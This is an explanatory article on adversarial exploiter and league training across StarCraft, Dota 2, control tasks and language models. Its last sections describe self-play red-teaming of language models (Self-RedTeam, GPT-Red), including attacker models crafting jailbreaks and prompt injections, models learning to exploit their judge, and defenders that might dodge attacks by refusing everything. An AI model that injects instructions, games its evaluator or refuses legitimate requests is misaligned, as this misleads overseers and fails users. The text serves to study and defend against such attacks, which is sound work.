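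DeepMind doesn't explain how MaNa won the exhibition game. He may have learned from his five defeats, but he was also facing a new agent with a harder, camera-based interface and only a week of training. The interface may not have mattered much, since the camera version was almost as strong as the one without a camera on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. One game is too little evidence to separate these explanations. It is also not evidence about the agents that reached Grandmaster, which came from a different league with dedicated exploiters. Huang and colleagues list AlphaStar's record against MaNa as five wins and one loss, but this combines results from different agents.

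### Sixty games against ROA-Star

Huang and colleagues designed their own human test around repeated play because people find an opponent's weaknesses over many games. Three professional Protoss players, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, each played 20 games against the main agent from ROA-Star's 50-day run, ten in one session and ten a week later. The players could watch replays and plan during the breaks, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to try different ways of finding weaknesses.

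| Player | World ranking among Protoss players | Final score, ROA-Star first | Most games ROA-Star can have won after the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 | 7 of 15 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 | 9 of 15 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 | 7 of 15 |

The last column is calculated from the early results. ROA-Star led all three players after three games and again after five, so it must have won at least three of the first five against each. That leaves at most 23 wins in the remaining 45 games, or 51%, compared with at least 60% in the first five. Huang and colleagues report that its win rate dropped as the players learned more about it and tested more strategies.

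The drop is more likely due to the players' learning than to chance, since they had time to study the agent and it could not learn from them. Some of the drop could still be chance, because an agent with an even chance in each game would take both of these early leads against all three players about 7% of the time.

The same thing may have happened against herO, then ranked second in the world among Protoss players. ROA-Star won their first best-of-three match 2–0 and lost the second 1–2. Five games are too few to show a trend, though they support the claim that the agent could compete with the best players.

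ROA-Star's final win rate was at least 50% against each of the three players in the 20-game series. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that the players found no strategy that could beat it continuously. The final scores don't establish this, because they combine games from before and after the players had learned. If an agent wins eight of the first ten games, and the player then finds a strategy that wins eight of the next ten, the final score is still 10–10.

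The scores make it unlikely that a player found a very strong exploit early. If Jieshi had found a plan by the second session that won nine games in ten, and had kept using it, ROA-Star would have needed to win nine of the first ten games to reach ten wins. Jieshi and MacSed also had a reason to repeat whatever worked, because they had chosen to be paid 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, while Cyan took a flat 100 yuan per game.

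But a weaker exploit could easily go unnoticed. A 10–10 score is compatible with a true win rate from about 30% to 70%, so a player with that score could have found a plan that wins 60% of games. Players would also lose some games while trying out new ideas, which would hide some of the benefit of a good one. In a better test, each player would choose their most successful strategy at the end and play another 20 games with it.

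All the games used one map, Kairos Junction, and both sides played Protoss, as in ROA-Star's training. AlphaStar's agents played on Battle.net against all three races, on maps they didn't choose. A different map changes where a player can hide buildings or attack, so ROA-Star might have weaknesses on other maps that these players had no chance to find.

Nobody ran the same series against AlphaStar or against a version of ROA-Star without its new exploiters. The only direct comparison is a video from Huang and colleagues in which AlphaStar loses to a cannon rush on Battle.net, while ROA-Star scouts and stops the same strategy when a professional uses it. ROA-Star's training also rewarded useful scouting, so its exploiters may not explain the difference.

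### OpenAI Five's public games

OpenAI Five, the successor to the one-on-one bot, controlled a full team of five heroes in Dota 2. It trained without exploiters, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known clever strategies could exploit its one-on-one bot, but did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. To find out, the company let anyone play the agent online for four days.

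Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, often because they were losing. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human victories. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that one team won ten games, almost a quarter of OpenAI Five's losses, and that three others each won three in a row. The team with ten wins may have found a repeatable way to win, or it may just have been very good. Neither Engadget nor Berner and colleagues say how many games it played or how it won.

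GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came only after 459 games, and that teams with at least one win won only 24% of their games. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the outlet that players had worked together to list the agent's weaknesses, but nobody had found the easy exploits common in hand-programmed bots.

That is a real achievement for self-play, but the test was less thorough than it looks from the huge number of games. The 3,193 teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, so most had little time to learn. Players could share what they discovered, which partly makes up for this, but four days is not long to find a difficult strategy and practise it as a team. The agent also played a reduced version of Dota 2 with 17 of its 117 heroes, which ruled out many strategies people might have tried.

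The results don't show that self-play is more robust than league training. ROA-Star won about 53% of its 60 long-series games, far below OpenAI Five's 99.4%, but its opponents were leading professionals who could prepare for each session. It won all 20 of its games against amateurs. The two agents also played different games, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and OpenAI Five's designers added variety to its training in other ways, by randomising the heroes and the items they bought. OpenAI Five's record does show that an agent can do very well against the public without exploiters, so a high win rate against the public is weak evidence that exploiters made an agent robust.

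### Low kicks in Street Fighter

In Street Fighter II, people beat trained agents with a much simpler plan. *FightLadder* (2024) describes these trials and was the first to report the experiment in which newly trained exploiters beat every method's agent. Ding's 2026 thesis also includes the trials.

The agents blocked when a person attacked, but a player who stayed in a defensive posture and used low kicks at the right moment could beat them "rather consistently". This strategy requires good timing but no complicated combinations of moves.

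The trials were informal, with no published count of players or games and no separate results for the league's agents. The agents were also not especially strong. In the researchers' ratings, the game's hardest built-in opponent scored 1,395 on the left side and 1,541 on the right, higher than most of the trained agents. The league's best agent rated above it on the left but slightly below it on the right. The low kicks therefore show that these agents had a simple weakness, but a much stronger league-trained agent might not share it.

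## Exploiter training in control, cooperation and language models

In StarCraft the two sides start out roughly equal, so an exploiter that wins 70% of its games has found something the main agent could do better. In many other tasks, an exploiter's success doesn't necessarily reveal a fixable weakness. An adversary that can feed a robot any sensor reading can make any robot fail, so there is nothing to learn from the failure. A teammate rewarded for lowering the team's score can simply stop working. The agent under attack can also defend itself in a useless way, as when a language model avoids giving harmful answers by refusing every request.

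Exploitability is hard to measure in such tasks, because nobody knows the value of the game for a wind farm or a shared kitchen. A bad result might then reflect the adversary's power and not the agent's weakness. Regret is an alternative measure that compares the agent with the best possible agent facing the same adversary:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \nu) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', \nu) - U(\pi, \nu)$$

Here U(π, ν) is the score of agent π when it faces adversary ν. If the adversary makes the task impossible, no agent can do better and the regret is zero, so an adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing by doing this. But regret can't correct a badly chosen score. If the score counts only harmful answers, a model that refuses everything has zero regret. Instead of using regret, most of the studies below restrict what the adversary may do, reward the agent for getting its job done, or both.

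### Sensor errors in a wind farm

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, put fixed limits on the adversary. They trained a controller for two simulated turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine's wake slows the wind reaching the back one. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind steers its wake aside, which reduces that turbine's power but may increase the pair's total. The controller's reward is the change in the pair's power from a baseline in which both turbines face the wind.

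The adversary receives the negative of this reward. It sees the true readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power, and adds errors to them before the controller receives them. Each error has a limit, such as 10° for wind direction, and can change by at most a tenth of that limit every ten seconds.

Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair:

- In the "arms race", each new controller trains only against the latest adversary, which trained against the previous controller.
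- In a scheme much like fictitious self-play, each new controller trains against a uniform mixture of all past adversaries and ordinary random noise.
- In co-training, the controller and the adversary learn at the same time, each against the other's current version.

They took the controller with the best average result from each scheme, added one trained only with random noise, and tested them all against the strongest adversaries from each scheme. The arms-race controller produced 7.9% more power than the baseline against its most damaging adversary. The worst reported results for its competitors were losses of 32% and 39%. The 39% loss came from the controller trained with random noise, which turned the turbines so far that real ones would probably have broken.

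The scheme that discards old opponents won, which seems to contradict a main reason for having a league, but the evidence is weak. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between training runs and that other random seeds would almost certainly give different ones. Choosing the best controller from each scheme also hides how erratic the arms race was. One of its controllers lost the ability to cope with random noise, and a later one lost the ability to work with accurate sensors. Controllers trained against all past adversaries did best with accurate sensors and with random noise in nearly every round, although after the eighth round they too lost their skill with accurate sensors.

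The 7.9% is also only the worst result from a few selected adversaries. In the arms race, adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, so a new adversary trained against the winning controller might have produced a worse result.

A conventional controller, which calculates the turbine angles from a model of the wakes, is a useful comparison. Quick and colleagues built it so that sensor errors could at worst return it to the baseline, and several adversaries pushed it almost exactly there. A fixed limit on the controller's actions prevented the large losses without any adversarial training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this controller's turbines always had the true average wind direction when they turned.

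The study uses separate attackers and, in one scheme, stored opponents. It does not reset exploiters as AlphaStar does, and it does not favour the most damaging adversaries.

### Racing against varied opponents

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) trains a racing drone against a league of 20 fixed opponents that differ in how they fly. Four of them learned to fly alone and ignore other drones, and the other 16 are copies, saved at various stages, of four drones that trained together. None is an exploiter, because none learned to find weaknesses in the drone being trained. In a drone race, an exploiter could beat its target by ramming it, which would end its own race as well.

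The learner faces its own past versions with 75% probability and opponents from the fixed pool otherwise. Its kth saved version is drawn with a weight of k<sup>0.9</sup>. With about 55 versions saved by the end of training, the newest is drawn about 37 times as often as the oldest. The weights depend only on the versions' age, whereas prioritised fictitious self-play would choose them by difficulty. Training took about 27 hours on a single graphics processor.

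In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, drones trained only against their own past versions completed about 80% of the course on average, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. The league version completed more of the course than any other and averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, almost as fast as the 4.93 seconds of drones that ignored their opponents and usually crashed. This test favours the league version because the field included the same two types of opponent as its fixed pool. In races between four copies of one policy, which avoid that problem, both versions completed about 90% of the course. With eight copies, twice as many drones as in training, the league version completed 56%, more than the version trained only against its own past.

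The drones that trained together learned to avoid particular partners rather than collisions in general, which is a risk of co-training. They hardly ever hit one another, because each had learned its own line around the course. But when each flew against copies of itself, the completion rate dropped to about 60%.

Geles and colleagues also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In four races with three autonomous drones and Schaepper, the drones completed 92% of the course on average, compared with 58% for Schaepper. The drones received precise positions from a motion-capture system, while he flew using an onboard camera. He was also trying to win, not to make the drones crash, so these races provide little evidence of how easily someone could exploit the drones.

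### Adversaries that make sense for some partner

Suppose two people meet in a corridor. The pair scores 1 point if they pass each other smoothly and 0 if they block each other. If the second person lies down on the floor, the pair scores −1 whatever the first person does. If an adversary trained to lower the score plays the second person, it will always lie down, and the first person will learn nothing about walking past people.

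*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, published in November 2025, uses a small game like this to introduce a restriction on adversaries. An adversary must play a best response to at least one policy that its partner might have:

$$\min_{\nu}\, U(\pi, \nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nu \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

BR(π′) is the set of best responses to partner π′. Lying down is not a best response to any partner, so the rule excludes it. Keeping left and keeping right both remain, because each is a best response to a partner who does the same. If the agent always keeps left, the adversary keeps right. The agent's safest policy is to choose each side half the time, which earns 0.5 on average with any partner the rule allows.

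The restriction makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game, because the adversary that hurts the agent most is already playing a best response to it. The restriction matters only in other games, where equilibrium strategies don't guarantee safety.

Searching directly for policies that satisfy the restriction is difficult, so the method gives the adversary a separate practice partner, called a manipulator. Training repeats these steps:

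1. The adversary practises with the manipulator and learns to get the highest score it can.
2. The updated adversary plays with the agent under test.
3. The manipulator changes its own behaviour so that its next practice with the adversary will make the adversary a worse partner for the agent.

The adversary itself has no reason to sabotage anything, because it learns only to score well with somebody. To influence the adversary, the manipulator has to calculate how its own behaviour affects the adversary's learning. If θ stands for the adversary's parameters and φ for the manipulator's, a simplified version of the two updates is

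$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta\, U(\theta, \phi), \qquad \phi' = \phi - \beta \nabla_\phi\, U(\pi, \theta')$$

where α and β set the step sizes. The second update depends on φ only through θ′, the adversary that practice with the manipulator produces. The adversary also does a small part of its training with the agent, so the manipulator can't succeed merely by making every real partner unfamiliar.

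The paper tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary found by the method. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Moving anticlockwise is sensible with a partner who does the same, so the agent could learn to handle it.

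Another experiment used a game in which two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. The researchers attacked trained agents with two kinds of restricted adversary. One tries to lower the agent's score, and the other tries to raise the agent's regret by looking for behaviour that the agent handles badly but a different agent could handle well.

| How the agent trained | Score in training | Against score-lowering adversary | Against regret-raising adversary |
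|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unrestricted adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Against a restricted adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a restricted, regret-raising adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Training against an unrestricted adversary failed completely because the adversary did not collect coins. Training against restricted adversaries raised an agent's worst score from 0.16 to 0.72 or 0.84. The self-play agent seems almost perfect against one adversary but loses most of its score against the other.

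Training the adversary on regret alone did not prevent sabotage. An adversary that can tell agents apart may cooperate with the agent used for comparison and sabotage the one under test. With an ordinary regret-based adversary, the agent scored only 0.13 in training.

The restriction is fairly loose, however, because an adversary needs to work well with only one possible partner, and that partner may behave unlike any the agent will ever meet. The agent and adversary train at the same time, without the stored opponents or resets used in a league.

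### Taking more than a fair share

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) came closer to league training in a study of six agents that share a resource. At each of 100 steps, every agent chooses whether to claim a single unit of the resource. If only one agent claims it, that agent gets the whole unit. If several claim it, a fraction c is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least.

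Fair agents usually leave units for those with less, so a selfish agent can take everything. The others can resist by claiming the same units. With c at 0.5, an agent that contests a unit gets 0.25 instead of nothing, and cuts the selfish agent's take from 1 to 0.25. But if all six always claimed, they would waste half the resource even with no selfish agent present. The agents therefore have to work out from one another's behaviour when to contest.

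Savcı measures exploitability as the selfish agents' share of the resource divided by their fair share:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share taken by selfish agents}}{\text{their fraction of the team}}$$

A score of 1 is exactly fair. With one selfish agent among six, a fair share is about 17% of what was delivered, so a score of 1.5 means that the selfish agent took 25%, and a score of 6 means that it took everything.

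Some of the fair agents trained against a fixed program that claims every unit. Others trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters, with each round adding a new agent trained to take as much as possible from the current team. Savcı then froze each team and trained a new exploiter against it. The last row shows how the fixed program performed against teams trained with the pool.

| | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
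|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the fixed program, fresh exploiter | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Trained with the pool, fresh exploiter | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Trained with the pool, program that always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

Against new exploiters, the pool reduced a lone selfish agent's share from 32–37% to 20–25%. These teams wasted no more than about 3% of the resource when nobody was selfish, so the gain didn't come from excessive caution.

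The fixed program did much better than the learned exploiters when contesting was costly. Savcı explains that training with the pool deters exploiters that respond to punishment. A learned exploiter hardly claimed anything until the last quarter of the game, when there was little time to punish it, whereas the fixed program keeps claiming even when punished. The teams trained against the fixed program had practised against this behaviour, so they might cope with it better.

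A larger share isn't necessarily a larger amount, though. With c at 0.9, a contested unit delivers only a tenth of its value. If the training runs were alike, a program that claims every unit and scores 3.93 can have collected at most about 16% of the resource, while the learned exploiter collected about 19%. The program's claims waste more than three quarters of the resource, and it gets most of what is left. Which exploit is worse depends on whether one cares about the selfish agent's gain, the other agents' losses or the inequality between them.

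The experiment also doesn't show that a pool is necessary. At the two lower levels of waste, Savcı compared training against the pool with training against one or four exploiters that kept learning alongside the team, and the results were statistically indistinguishable. Facing exploiters that learn seems to matter more than storing old ones, at least in this small game.

Savcı also applied the same pool training to agents using three other fairness methods. Except at the lowest level of waste, none of these methods produced agents that were both efficient and hard to exploit. Savcı attributes this to the methods' objectives, but the agents also used different neural networks, and in a separate experiment the choice of network changed exploitability considerably.

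### Language models that attack and defend

People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material, such as an email or web page, that the model reads while working for somebody else. Testing a model for such weaknesses is called red teaming. Developers have usually collected attacks that worked, trained the model to resist them, and repeated the process.

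Self-play turns this into a continuous loop. An attacking model writes an attack and a defending model responds. A judge, which may be a program or another language model, decides whether the attack worked, and reinforcement learning updates the attacker and defender. The judge replaces a game's rules, but unlike the rules of Go, it can be wrong, so a model may learn to exploit the judge instead of its opponent.

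*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop, called Self-RedTeam, in which a single network plays both roles. It starts from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar in form. As attacker, the network rewrites a request to make it harder to judge. As defender, it answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The defender earns reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward whenever the defender fails. The attacker also earns reward for keeping the request's original intent, so it can't win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

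Liu and colleagues prove that if training reached a Nash equilibrium, the judge would rate the defender's answer to every possible prompt as safe. They assume that a refusal scores zero, so the defender can always score at least zero by refusing. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better to refuse. But a model that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem does not rule out needless refusals. The harmless requests used in training discourage them. Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and the extra rewards make the game no longer exactly zero-sum.

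The team compared self-play with training the same model only as a defender against fixed attacks. Some versions also trained on ordinary conversations. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The last column gives its win rate against GPT-4o in following general instructions.

| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | General win rate |
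|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and conversations | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model harder to exploit than training on fixed attacks did, with or without the conversations. Without them, self-play greatly reduced the quality of the model's general answers. Adding them restored that quality but made the model somewhat easier to exploit. The trade-off was worse for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from another family. Even with conversations, its general win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%.

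The requests in the table come from the same data set as the training requests, although the training used only their plain forms. Attacks that adapt to the model are a harder test. After self-play, the success rate of an automated multi-turn attacker fell from 76% to 66%, and the rates for two single-message attack methods fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. Separate judges scored these tests, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to satisfy its training judge. But Liu and colleagues did not train a new attacker by reinforcement learning against the finished model, as researchers did in Go.

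Like exploiters that keep finding the same trick, the trained attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attempts when the defender stayed fixed. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attempts, presumably because the defender learned to resist each one in turn.

Other groups have tried related designs. Liu and colleagues list two concurrent systems, AdvGame and WaltzRL, that train attackers and defenders together, and a third that trains whole populations to resist prompt injection.

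### GPT-Red

OpenAI used a much larger version of the loop in 2026, mainly for prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. Training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models.

In each episode, the defender works on an ordinary task such as searching the web or editing files. GPT-Red may change only one assigned part of what the defender reads, and it can try out drafts on the defender before submitting an attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the limits and give them no reward. The defender is rewarded for both resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it has an incentive to keep working. The limits stop GPT-Red from winning by breaking the defender's tools.

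In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against several defenders with different strengths, so that it had to look for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one often failed against the others.

A smaller experiment trained defenders against three kinds of attacker and compared how robust the defenders became. The first attacker was a frozen model that followed written instructions, the second was the same kind of frozen model but could test its attacks on the defender first, and the third learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out of training. This supports training the attacker, but doing so takes extra computing power, so the result doesn't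 show how best to use a fixed amount of it.

Both systems keep some parts of AlphaStar's league and leave out others.

| | AlphaStar's league | Self-RedTeam | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Nine separate networks | Same network as the defender | One separate network |
| Agents under attack | Three main agents | One | Several defenders |
| Stored past opponents | Almost 900 players | None | Earlier OpenAI models as defenders, but no pool of past attackers |
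| Resets | Yes | No | None described |

GPT-Red almost reverses the league's arrangement by training one attacker against many targets. Variety comes from the differences between those targets rather than from resets. Without a pool of past attackers, defenders might forget how to resist attacks that GPT-Red no longer uses. Wallace and colleagues did check the attacker for forgetting, and found that later versions were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking both old and new defenders.

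The model that OpenAI released was not one of these defenders. After training GPT-Red, the company used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, much as a main agent trains against a frozen exploiter. Wallace and colleagues held out several kinds of test:

- They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some data sets and all tasks in which the model works as a programming agent. Its success at resisting attacks rose above 50% on all of these tests and reached 89% on the best.
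- In scenarios from a public competition, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded.
- GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from that competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement (July 15, 2026) reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, placed in the conversation itself, still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

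These are large improvements, and GPT-Red is a demanding test. In the same scenarios, it found successful attacks on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and the people in the competition had never attacked GPT-5.6. KataGo's patched networks also resisted old attackers, then lost to newly trained ones. The closest equivalent test would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6, but neither document reports doing this. Comparisons with earlier models also can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because GPT-5.6 differs from them in other ways and some of them had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

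OpenAI states that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. It says it tested both claims, but the announcement gives no figures.
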